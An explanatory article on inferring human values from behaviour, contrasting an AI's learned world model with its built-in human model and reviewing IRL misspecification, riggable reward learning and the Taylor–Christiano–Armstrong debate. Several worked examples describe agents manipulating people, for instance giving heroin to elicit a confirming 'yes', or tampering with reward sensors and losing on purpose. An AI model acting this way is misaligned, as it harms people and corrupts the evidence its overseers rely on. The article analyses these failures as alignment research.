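# Conflict between an AI's world model and its built-in model of the human

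## What are the two models of the person, and why would one AI have both?

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some account of what they want. People are bad at writing one down, so researchers have designed systems that infer it from behavior, such as the routes people drive, the answers they prefer, and when they reach for the off switch. Each design assumes something about how wants lead to actions, usually that people tend to pick what is better for them. The same system may also learn a lot about people from ordinary data, including that this assumption is often false.

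Suppose a person leaves home at half past five, walks to a café that closed at five, tries the door and goes home. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, use a similar case in an essay on how inference from behaviour goes wrong. If a system observing the walk assumes that the person knew everything relevant, it can't explain the trip as a wish for coffee, because the person would have known the café was closed. It infers instead that the person likes walks. Now suppose the same system also has a map with opening hours, a clock, and years of data on how people behave at locked doors. Those data suggest that the person got the closing time wrong. The system then has good evidence of a mistake, but it still records a preference for walks because it still assumes the person knew the café was closed.

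A reward function, R, is a numerical score over outcomes or actions that represents what someone values. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The world model, P, is what the AI has learned about how the world behaves, including what people will do. The human model, Q, is the assumed link from a person's values to their behaviour, which the AI uses to infer values from behaviour. So P gives the probability that this person will walk to the café at half past five, while Q gives the probability that someone with a particular reward function would do so. (In reinforcement learning, Q usually stands for the value of an action instead.) Researchers use "planner" for the procedure, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into their policy, so Q is a guess about the person's planner.

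### How behaviour becomes evidence about values

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way and infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A handful of observed actions usually fits many reward functions, so Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proposed computing a probability for each candidate by Bayes' rule:

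Pr(R | actions) ∝ Pr(R) × Q(a₁ | s₁, R) × Q(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

a₁ is the action the person took in situation s₁, and Pr(R) is the prior, the probability the system gave to R before watching anyone. ∝ means that the system rescales the results so that they add up to one. The Q terms are the likelihood, which is how probable the observed actions would be if R were the person's true reward function. The system can multiply these terms together because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person follows one unchanging policy. They also assume that the person is always trying to maximise total reward and never just experimenting.

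Everything such a system learns about values passes through Q, so the choice of Q matters a great deal. The common choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

Q(a | s, R) = exp(β × value of a) ÷ [the sum of exp(β × value of b) over all available options b]

The value of an option is the reward it leads to under R, including the reward from later consequences. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), varying β from zero to infinity moves the model from completely random choice to perfect choice.

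The café shows how the formula works. Let the person have two options, walking to the café or staying at home, and let staying at home be worth 0. Under one candidate reward function the person is a coffee lover: a cup is worth 3 and the walk costs 1. Under the other they are a walk lover: the walk is worth 2 and coffee nothing. A system that assumes full knowledge has to value the trip at −1 for the coffee lover, who supposedly knew that the door would be locked. Starting from even odds between the two candidates, the formula gives these figures:

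| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a coffee lover makes the trip | 27% | 5% |
| Chance that a walk lover makes the trip | 88% | 99.8% |
| Probability of "walk lover" after one trip | 77% | 95% |

The more rational the system assumes the person is, the more confident it becomes in the wrong conclusion. If Q allowed for a person who thinks the café is open, the trip would be worth 3 − 1 = 2 to the coffee lover, the same as to the walk lover, and observing the trip would leave the odds between them even.

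Repetition makes the mistake worse. At β = 1, each trip multiplies the odds in favour of "walk lover" by about 3.3, so if someone misremembers the Sunday closing time five weeks running, the odds reach about 377 to 1. The Boltzmann formula treats each error as independent, whereas a person with a false belief errs in the same direction each time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn that if a systematic bias keeps someone from choosing what they prefer, a model that allows only for random error may conclude that they do not prefer it.

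The formula does have a principled justification. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a person whose choices fall, on average, a set distance short of the best available. Of all the distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the least further structure. It is therefore a reasonable choice for a designer who knows how far short people fall but nothing about the ways they do so. Psychologists know a good deal about those ways, but the formula is still used. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adopts it for a person who is still finding out what they like, and has to add a separate assumption about learning because Boltzmann rationality by itself describes only a failure to optimise.

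### Why a good predictor does not remove the need for Q

Predictors of human behaviour are now good enough to raise the question of why designers don't drop Q and rely on P. Binz and colleagues built *Centaur* (2024) by further training a language model on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) gives the number of experiments as 160. Centaur predicts the behaviour of people absent from its training data better than task-specific cognitive models do. It also seems to have learned something specific to humans, since in one study using economic games it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's responses with 35%.

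General-purpose language models also have some of this ability. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, asked several models, the newest of which was GPT-5, to predict individual choices biased by the wording of the options or by a preference for the status quo. Results were mixed across problems, but giving the models the preceding conversation significantly improved accuracy on several.

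A model can predict a person's behavior perfectly and still fail to identify what the person values. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. The café is an easier case, but it has the same gap between prediction and values. P may contain the fact that people who look up the opening hours stay at home. To conclude from this that "they wanted coffee", the system must also assume that an informed choice reveals more about a person's values than an uninformed one. Most people would accept that assumption, but it is normative, meaning that it concerns what counts as a value or a mistake, and observation cannot supply it.

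The alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, which amounts to a flawless P. The problem is then to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy" goal inference problem, because it removes every practical obstacle, and judged it wide open. Later proofs showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what a person wants. Making the model more accurate, the usual aim in machine learning, doesn't help, because perfect accuracy only yields perfect mimicry.

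Mimicry is enough for some purposes. A car that drives as well as a good driver is useful, and Christiano grants that a simple error model has worked so far in narrow domains like this. But mimicry is not enough for tasks like designing a city or running a company, where people want an AI to do better than the experts it learned from. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes this aim as learning what people care about well enough that an AI optimising for it can exceed human performance. Such an AI has to know which parts of human behaviour to keep and which to discard, and an accurate record of the behaviour does not contain that information. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

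Ramachandran and Amir give a more practical reason for inferring rewards, which is that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. If the café moves across town, an AI that has only copied the person's route will go to the old location, but one that knows they want coffee can plan a new route.

### Where four designs make the assumption

In IRL, the assumption is about the person being watched. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, lists the usual versions: the person acts optimally, follows the Boltzmann formula, or follows a related rule that maximises causal entropy. All are far simpler than the real relation between human preferences and behaviour.

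Reward modelling applies the same idea to judgements. People compare pairs of outputs, and a network called a reward model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. Developers then train another model to produce outputs that score highly. The Boltzmann formula, applied to two options, links the scores to the judgements. According to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, developers typically treat β as a constant for all annotators and comparisons.

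In an assistance game, the human and the AI share one reward function, the human's, which only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced this kind of game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), partly because ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for teaching. For example, someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot doesn't show it where the spare beans are. The game's optimal solution pairs the AI's policy with a human policy that plays its part perfectly, so the AI assumes the human follows that policy and interprets their actions accordingly.

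Debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner, relies on an assumption about the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) still treats a closely related claim as the central premise. Debate does not need to infer a reward function, but it does treat a human verdict as evidence of the truth.

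### Wrong, uncertain and contradicted human models

A human model is wrong when people do not behave as it assumes. This is called misspecification when none of the hypotheses the AI can consider is true. Suppose a system assumes the person has full knowledge, and the system itself has no clock or map. It misreads the walk to the café, and nothing else in the system conflicts with the misreading.

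An uncertain human model assigns probability to several possible links between a person's values and behaviour. Evans and colleagues built one, and in one of their examples a simulated person takes a long route to a vegetarian café in a neighbourhood where the noodle shop is closed. Their program considers that the person may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, acting at random, or heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Under the last explanation, it infers a strong taste for noodles. This uncertainty helps only if one of the hypotheses is close to the truth.

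A human model is contradicted when the same AI's other knowledge shows it to be false. The world model P includes the clock and the map, while the built-in human model Q assumes the person has full knowledge, so P and Q conflict about the person at the café door. An agent that uses P to predict people but Q to interpret their behaviour is a two-model agent. The conflict lasts if Q is a fixed human model, meaning that the designers set it and no amount of data can revise it. More evidence about how people err then improves the agent's predictions but doesn't change its interpretations.

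In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) complained that IRL and assistance games leave their model of the human underspecified. In the comments, jessicata reconstructed the worry as an agent with a predictive model P and a separate model Q linking values to actions, noted that the two were inconsistent, and added that nobody had advocated this as a good way to learn human values. Armstrong rejected parts of the reconstruction but agreed that P only predicts, which makes it useless for finding out what people value, and that Q is there to deduce values. Christiano replied that having separate models was "already quite weird". The usual design has a single model in which values appear as hidden variables, and the AI uses it both to interpret people and to plan.

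Christiano's objection seems right about textbook designs, but it has less force against the systems engineers now build, because the two models tend to come from different sources. Knowledge of human error comes from general training on text and data, whether or not anyone asked for it. The human model is a modelling choice, often a single line in a training objective. The remedy that Horter and colleagues propose for reward modelling depends on this separation. They ask a language model whether a given human judgement looks biased, and lower β for that judgement if it does. A language model can do this only because it has learned things about people that the standard formula leaves out. Reward modelling is a looser arrangement than an agent that explicitly plans with P and interprets with Q, but it already combines broad knowledge of human error with a rule for reading human judgements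 that doesn't use that knowledge.

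## What does an agent do when its two models disagree?

An agent that holds both P and Q has to combine them whenever it compares actions, because how good an action looks depends on how the person will respond and on what the response reveals about their values. The clearest account of how it might combine them is a reconstruction by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, posted under the name jessicata in the comments on Armstrong's post of 15 September 2016. Armstrong's post argued that an agent whose goal is whatever it learns about human values has a reason to manipulate the learning. For instance, it could force a person to confirm that they want something easy to provide. Taylor doubted this argument and made up a numerical example about heroin to show why, before writing the model down.

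### How the agent scores an action

In Taylor's reconstruction, the AI takes an action a, the person responds with an action h, and the world ends up in a state w. The built-in side of the agent consists of Q(R), a prior over the person's reward function R (which Taylor writes as U), and the human model Q(h | R, a), which gives the probability that someone with reward function R would respond with h after the AI did a. The learned side consists of P(h | a), which predicts how the person will in fact respond, and P(w | a, h), which predicts the resulting state of the world.

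When the person responds, the agent updates its view of their values by Bayes' rule, as in IRL, using only Q. Its new probability for R is Q(R | h, a).

Before acting, it gives each available action a score:

score(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × [Σ_w P(w | a, h) × [Σ_R Q(R | h, a) × R(w)]]

The innermost sum is the value the agent would assign to a state of the world, given what it would believe about the person's values after seeing response h. The outer sums average that value over the states and responses that P predicts. So the agent uses P to predict which evidence it will see and Q to interpret that evidence.

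### The heroin example

Suppose an AI can give a person heroin or leave them alone. It initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin. The drug is worth +5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who dislikes it, and going without is worth 0 to both. Afterwards the person says whether they like heroin, and Q assumes that they answer correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they were given the drug.

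Taylor worked through the case of an agent that uses Q for everything, including predictions. This Q-only agent values giving the person heroin at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1, so it refrains. The prospect of hearing the person's answer doesn't change this expected value. The agent expects a "yes" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%, which would raise its belief that the person likes heroin to 0.32 ÷ 0.44 = 73%. It expects a "no" with probability 56%, which would lower the belief to 14%. Giving heroin is worth +2.27 at the higher belief and −3.57 at the lower one, and the average weighted by the probability of each answer is again −1.

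Taylor gave only a formula for the two-model agent, but the same numbers can go into it. If P contains the fact that everyone who receives heroin says they like it, the agent is certain it will hear "yes". It still uses Q to interpret that "yes", as an answer from someone who is right 80% of the time. Its score for giving the drug is therefore the full +2.27, so it gives the drug.

A well-informed agent with a single model would also know that everyone says "yes" after the drug, but it would use that knowledge to interpret the answer too. If people who like heroin and people who dislike it are equally certain to say "yes", the answer carries no information, so the belief stays at 40% and the score at −1.

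| | Expected chance of a "yes" after the drug | Belief that the person likes heroin after a "yes" | Score for giving the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-only agent | 44% | 73% | −1 |
| Two-model agent | 100% | 73% | +2.27 |
| Well-informed agent | 100% | 40% | −1 |

With these numbers, the two-model agent gives the drug whenever P puts the chance of a "yes" above 61%, so P doesn't have to be certain. The result depends a good deal on how reliable Q assumes people are. If P is certain of a "yes", the agent gives the drug whenever the reliability Q assumes is higher than the prior probability that the person dislikes heroin. An agent that assumed 99% reliability would give heroin to someone it was 98% sure would dislike it. As with the walk to the café, assuming the person is more rational makes the error worse, but here the agent also has a motive to bring about the behaviour it will misread.

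### A change of belief that the agent can foresee

The two-model agent starts at 40% and knows that if it gives the drug it will end at 73%. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning rules this out. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the rule its name: the probability that someone expects to hold after seeing the evidence must equal the probability they hold now. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E, it follows in one line from the definition of conditional probability:

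Pr(H) = Pr(H | E) × Pr(E) + Pr(H | not E) × Pr(not E)

The Q-only agent satisfies the equation, since 73% × 44% + 14% × 56% = 40%. The two-model agent takes the conditional probabilities from Q but the weights from P, and gets 73% × 100% + 14% × 0% = 73%. The equation holds only when every term comes from the same distribution. Yudkowsky's corollary is that a true Bayesian can look for evidence that tests a theory but not for evidence that confirms it, because no plan raises expected confidence. The two-model agent can look for confirming evidence, and the more strongly it believes "likes heroin", the better the drug looks to it.

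This rule is closely related to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle of reflection, on which someone who knows what their probability will be tomorrow should adopt it today. That would be bad advice in the heroin case, since the agent would become 73% confident that the person likes heroin based on an answer that the drug itself produces. The two-model agent fits two standard exceptions to the principle that Rescorla (2016) mentions in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*: people who know that their later belief will rest on misleading evidence, and people who know that they will not take their evidence properly into account.

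Van Fraassen argued for reflection on the grounds that anyone who violates it will accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, an agent that always traded at its current odds would sell a ticket paying a dollar if the person likes heroin for 40 cents, then buy it back for 73 cents after the "yes". Rescorla replies that violating reflection does not by itself expose anyone to a sure loss, because the loss is certain only if the bookmaker can read the agent's later beliefs without error. That seems right. Foreseeing that one will be misled is not irrational, but a sensible agent that foresaw it would discount the later belief. The two-model agent's fault is that it uses that belief to decide what to do now.

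Trying to repair this by having the agent judge every action by its present beliefs about values can make it avoid learning which values are right. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is evenly split on whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before acting. If it judges its future conduct by its present values, asking has an expected value of 1 and not asking 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it judges each outcome by the values it would hold by then, asking has an expected value of 2, so it asks. An agent therefore has to give some weight to what it will learn if it is to seek information about its values.

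Armstrong therefore proposed that the learning satisfy "conservation of expected ethics", which means that whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign later to each candidate set of values must equal the probability it assigns now. The two-model agent clearly fails this condition. In *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, Armstrong (2016) points out that meeting it is not sufficient either. An agent that learns by asking people questions could build a robot that rewires them to answer at random. The agent can't predict which way its belief will move, so the condition holds, but the answers are worthless. The 2015 paper had already tightened the condition to require that it also hold given any particular fact, because in some cases an agent can leave the overall average unchanged and still gain by avoiding some piece of knowledge.

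### Christiano's objection

Christiano thought the problem came from setting up the agent wrongly. In the usual Bayesian design, a person's values are fixed before the AI does anything, and the person's statements are effects of those values. Taylor likewise read assistance games as treating the human's reward function as a fact about the past. An agent built this way can learn about the values but cannot push its expected belief about them in one direction.

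Christiano claimed that this holds even if the human model is badly wrong. Suppose the designers assume that people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says they like death really does, and suppose the AI could easily make someone say it. If the AI recognises that its own action caused the statement, it learns nothing from the statement. If it doesn't recognise this, it sees no reason to take that action. "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior," Christiano wrote. Christiano thought of two exceptions but expected nobody to build either. Designers might dictate how the AI updates on its observations without giving it a model of where they come from, or they might make the person's values an effect of the AI's actions.

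Christiano is right about an agent that uses one probability distribution throughout, as the Q-only agent in the heroin example shows. The two-model agent escapes the dilemma because P includes the drug's effect on the answer and Q does not. This is a case of Christiano's first exception, since the planning part of the agent treats Q only as a rule for turning answers into beliefs about values.

Everitt and Hutter (2016) had described a two-model agent in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* four months before Christiano asked whether anyone had proposed using two models in this way, but nobody in the thread mentioned it. Their agent uses one distribution to predict states of the world and incoming rewards, and another to infer the true reward function from those rewards. Its formula for the value of an action has the same structure as Taylor's score, and they say that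 IRL fits the scheme if the human's actions replace the reward signal. They present this agent mainly as a warning. In their example, it plays chess and considers two reward functions. It gives probability 2/3 to the true one, on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another, on which losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 on both. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and tamper with its reward sensor so that it reads +1. That reading is possible after a loss only if losing is good, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and values the loss at +1.

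Everitt and Hutter's remedy keeps both distributions and forbids any action after which the two give different probabilities to the evidence. In the heroin example, the probability of a "yes" is 100% under P and 44% under Q, so the rule forbids the drug. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this restriction values actions by its current beliefs about the reward function and gains nothing by tampering with the evidence. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always tampered with its reward, while the restricted agent took only actions that passed the test. Under most settings, only actions leading to honest states passed.

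The proof assumes that the two distributions agree whenever nobody has tampered with anything, and a wrong human model breaks that assumption. Suppose sober people report their tastes correctly 95% of the time, but the rate in Q is 80%. The probability that an undrugged person says "yes" is then 41% under P and 44% under Q. Applied strictly, the rule now also forbids leaving the person alone, so the agent has no permitted action. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens when the distributions agree only approximately, which is the most important question about the scheme for an agent whose human model is wrong about people in general.

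Christiano also objected, more practically, that an agent with a bad Q will perform badly whatever else it has, so a second model hardly helps. The heroin example supports this if someone else gives the person heroin and the person says they like it. The Q-only agent had no incentive to cause this, but after the "yes" its credence rises to 73%, and it now scores a further dose at +2.27. After a second "yes" its credence is 91%. Taylor conceded in the thread that an AI that has already manipulated someone into liking heroin will go on to confirm that they want it. A coherent agent with a wrong human model has no motive to produce misleading evidence, but it is just as easily misled by evidence it didn't produce.

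### Armstrong's reply

Armstrong did not think the two-model agent stated the worry fairly. Suppose Q is as simple as possible, so that the human always takes the best action available. P predicts that a person who has had heroin forced on them will take more, and that a person who has not will refuse it. Taylor would say that P contradicts Q, but Armstrong answered that it does so only if we assume that a taste for heroin doesn't depend on how the heroin arrived. A perfectly rational person could like heroin only when someone forces it on them, or could like it "if X happens", where X is an unrelated event that occurs only when the AI forces the drug on them. In another of Armstrong's examples, someone with a gun to their head says that they are maximally happy. An AI with a sensible model of people would conclude that they are lying, but an AI that models people as always rational would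 conclude that they love being threatened.

Armstrong's argument works with a candidate reward function that values a further dose at +5 if the first was forced and −5 if it was not. Combined with the assumption that the person is perfectly rational, this function predicts everything that P predicts, so the agent can use one model for everything. The agent can also be nearly certain of this reward function before it acts, and its belief won't change afterwards, so it conserves expected evidence. It meets Christiano's requirement in full, but it still forces heroin on the person and expects to collect +5.

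But the reply is incomplete, because what someone does after a forced dose shows whether they prefer more heroin to no more heroin once they have had it, but not whether they prefer being forced to being left alone. If we add a penalty of 20 for being forced, the new reward function predicts the same choices, but forcing the drug now scores −15. The behaviour in Armstrong's example fits both reward functions, so the choice between them depends on the prior over reward functions.

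Armstrong's later post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* makes the same point more generally. It describes an assistance game in which the robot can make a manipulative first move, such as drugging or tricking the human. The human pursues one goal if the robot makes the move and another if it doesn't. If reward functions can depend on the whole history of the game, this human is always perfectly rational under one of them. The robot is then "technically immune" to bias, because it is only learning about a compound reward that already existed. In practice it still chooses which half of the compound to satisfy, and it will pick the easier half. The post adds that rescaling or shifting either half leaves the human's behaviour unchanged, so the outcome also depends on the prior.

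A designer could try to use this by choosing a prior that makes the two halves equally attractive, which would remove the incentive to manipulate. Armstrong doubts that this can be done in general, because an AI has no natural way to tell a compound reward from a basic one. A preference for simple hypotheses might not help either, because a model on which people approximately maximise the stimulation of their opioid receptors is much simpler than a real person. The person's conduct before the manipulation might help, since someone who fights off the needle gives evidence that force is bad for them. According to the post, this works only if they see the manipulation coming and can communicate what they want.

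Christiano is right that an agent which reasons coherently about fixed values doesn't try to steer its own beliefs, but Armstrong is also right that such an agent can still act as a manipulator would if its reward functions are flexible enough to explain every human mistake as a preference. How often it would do so depends on the prior, which neither of them specified. Christiano did not claim to have a good model of the human, and told Armstrong that the difficulty of building one was a more direct criticism of IRL than the argument about manipulation.

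### When an agent can steer its own learning

The two-model agent is one of a wider class of agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treats this class formally. It defines a learning process as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given everything the agent has done and seen. The process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over its uncertainty, and *riggable* otherwise. The process meets the stronger condition of being *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only discovering a fact about its environment that its actions cannot alter.

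In the running example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will choose whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Banking has a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favor, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

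So the same rule for learning from answers is harmless under one set of beliefs about the parents but open to rigging under another. The same is true of the two-model agent's rule for reading people. That rule comes from Q, and if Q were true it would be uninfluenceable, as Christiano said. But the agent plans with P, and under P the expected result depends on whether it gives the drug.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with money one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step lowers the reward by 0.1. They compared an ordinary agent, which adopts the first answer it hears, with one whose goal is fixed as whatever the mother would say if asked. They counted the mother's answer as correct.

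| What the agent knows about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the agent with the fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin flip | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

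The ordinary agent makes a detour to ask the mother even when it knows she will say "banker", because only hearing the answer changes its goal. Going straight for the money would do better on both candidate reward functions. When the agent knows that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids asking, because while it stays undecided it can credit itself with half the banker's reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy is certain to do worse than an alternative on every reward function the agent is considering.

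The coin-flip case is unriggable, but the agent still loses more than half of its expected reward, because the father's answer counts as much as the mother's and takes fewer steps to get. In a more extreme example from the paper, a coin toss will decide whether an agent plays white or black at chess. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it wants black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. It makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning, and the swap passes the test for unriggability because the odds of each goal are still one half.

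The agent with the fixed goal illustrates Armstrong and colleagues' remedy, which works for any learning process. The designers pick a default policy, and the agent's goal becomes the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. They compare this to telling an AI to maximise the reward that someone would have written on a slip in an envelope if nobody had ever switched the AI on. The AI can still write its own slip, but doing so gives it no information about what the other one would have contained. If the default in the heroin example is to leave the person alone, the agent's goal depends on what they would have said sober, and a "yes" under the influence doesn't change it. If P and Q agree about sober people, giving the drug scores −1 again.

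This remedy requires the designers to define the default. In the family example, the AI also needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", which the paper leaves unsolved. The paper also warns that a process which lets people modify it while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the people in charge would have to get much of it right in advance. The remedy also doesn't correct a wrong human model. The person who walked to the closed café did so without any influence from an AI, so an agent that learns only from what people would have done without it will still interpret that walk through Q and conclude that they like walks.

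## What does inverse reinforcement learning conclude when its human model is wrong?

If a system misinterprets a person's walk to a closed café, each repetition of the walk makes it more confident in its mistake. More data can reinforce a wrong conclusion even when some of the person's behaviour is evidence for the right one, because IRL selects the reward function that best predicts the behaviour under its human model, Q. When Q is wrong, that may not be the person's actual reward function.

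### Why more data does not help

Suppose an office worker would rather take the stairs than the lift, but out of habit takes the lift 70% of the time. A system watches, applies the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and tries to infer g, the value of the lift minus the value of the stairs. With two options the formula becomes

Q(lift | g) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−g))

This equals 70% when g = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The system concludes that the worker prefers the lift by 0.85, which is the wrong direction.

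The system grows more confident in the wrong answer as it sees more trips. Suppose it considers only two candidates, that the lift is worth 1 more than the stairs or that the stairs are worth 1 more than the lift. Each lift ride multiplies the odds in favour of the lift by e, about 2.7, and each climb divides them by e. Ten typical trips contain seven rides and three climbs, so the odds in favour of the lift, the wrong candidate, become e⁴, or about 55 to 1. After fifty trips they are about 485 million to 1. If the system instead considers every possible value of g, its estimate settles at 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.22 after 100 trips and 0.02 after 10,000.

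The same reasoning applies to any set of reward functions. The logarithm of the odds between two of them is a sum with one term for each observed action, and over many actions the average term settles at a fixed number. The odds therefore grow or shrink exponentially. The winner is the reward function with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour:

divergence of R = Σₐ P(a) × ln[P(a) ÷ Q(a | R)]

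P(a) is how often the person really takes action a, which a good world model would also predict. The divergence is zero when Q, applied to R, gives the right frequencies, and it grows as the predictions get worse. If Q is correct, the true reward function has a divergence of zero, the lowest possible. If Q is wrong, another reward function may predict better than the true one, and Bayes' rule then assigns it more and more probability. Many IRL methods pick the single best-fitting reward function instead of assigning a probability to each. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), these methods minimise the average of −log Q over the observed actions, so with enough data they choose the same reward function that Bayes' rule favours.

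If the stairs are really worth 1 more to the worker, the true reward function has a divergence of 0.40 and the false one has 0. The false one predicts the worker's behaviour perfectly, so checking predictive accuracy would not reveal the error.

In other cases no reward function fits. Suppose the habit takes hold only when the worker is tired, so they take the lift on 20% of mornings and 70% of evenings. If the system assumes that g is the same all day, its best fit is the overall rate of 45%, which gives g = −0.20. The sign is now right, but the morning choices alone would have given −1.39. The predicted rate of 45% is far too high for mornings and far too low for evenings, and the system still becomes more confident in −0.20 with every trip.

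Habits are only one way for this to happen. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a system wrongly believes an action was available to someone, it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. Someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it may seem to enjoy resetting passwords. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked. A system that sorts video into actions has to decide whether that blow counts as a choice, and its decision becomes an assumption about values that cannot be checked against the video.

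### A procrastinator who seems not to care

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case in which the system's error grows for days and then partly disappears. In it, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working carries a penalty of 1, and waiting carries none. Finishing brings a reward R, less a tiny penalty for each day of delay. The system knows the penalties and has to infer R. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the ninth.

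A hyperbolic discounter, for whom a reward loses much of its value over the first stretch of delay and less over later stretches, can easily behave like this. One common form of hyperbolic discounting divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. Suppose the work costs 1 and the reward R is 2.4, arriving the day after the work. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2, while working tomorrow seems worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3. Alice puts the task off, and the next day the same calculation leads her to put it off again. On the last day she can't delay any longer, so she does the work, because 0.2 is better than nothing. She behaves this way even though she values the finished paper at more than twice the cost of the work.

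Steinhardt and Evans ran two versions of IRL on the simulated choices. The "Optimal" version assumed Alice was rational apart from random noise of unknown size. The "Possibly Discounting" version also allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After six days of waiting, the Optimal version assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning the task was not worth the effort to Alice. The Possibly Discounting version never assigned this a high probability.

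Alice's decision to work on the ninth day fits badly with what the Optimal version had concluded. That version can adjust only R and the noise, so it explains all nine days as very noisy behaviour. Such behaviour carries almost no information about how much Alice cares, so the estimate of R jumps back to about where it stood before the first day. Steinhardt and Evans expect the gap between the two versions to widen with a longer deadline.

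The noise term therefore lets the system drop a conclusion that the last day contradicts. But it also treats a regular and well-known human pattern as random, so the system doesn't learn that Alice procrastinates or that she cares about the paper. The recovery depends on watching until the deadline, so an assistant that tidied up Alice's to-do list on the seventh day would delete the paper with high confidence. The Possibly Discounting version did better because its designers had included the right bias among the possibilities. Whether a system could learn the biases instead is a separate problem.

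Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict 100%, but small errors about how the work leads to the goal may pull it below 99%. Training for accurate prediction would then select the reward function that is completely wrong about what the person wants. The longer people work before they reach a goal, the smaller the share of their behaviour that reveals it.

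One objection is that people's behaviour reflects the goals they are working towards. A student preparing for an exam skips the chapters it won't cover, and a system that understood this would predict the details of the student's behaviour better. Steinhardt and Evans accept this point but are wary of relying on it, because simple models have beaten more faithful ones before. In language modelling, programs that predicted each word from the few words before it did better than programs built on grammatical trees, even though linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure. Steinhardt and Evans tentatively suggest giving more weight to the predictions that bear most closely on the reward function, such as what happens on day 100. Identifying those predictions requires knowing in advance which moments matter, which is already part of a model of the human.

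### How far off can the inferred reward be?

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters a good deal whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. To study this, Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. They measure the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, the numbers that define a reward function.

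Their first theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any set of observed actions and any limit on the error in the human model, however small. It shows that some possible person fits within that limit even though the squared distance between their true reward and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible. Each observed action is also the one this person is most likely to take, so the result doesn't depend on an unlucky sample in the ordinary sense.

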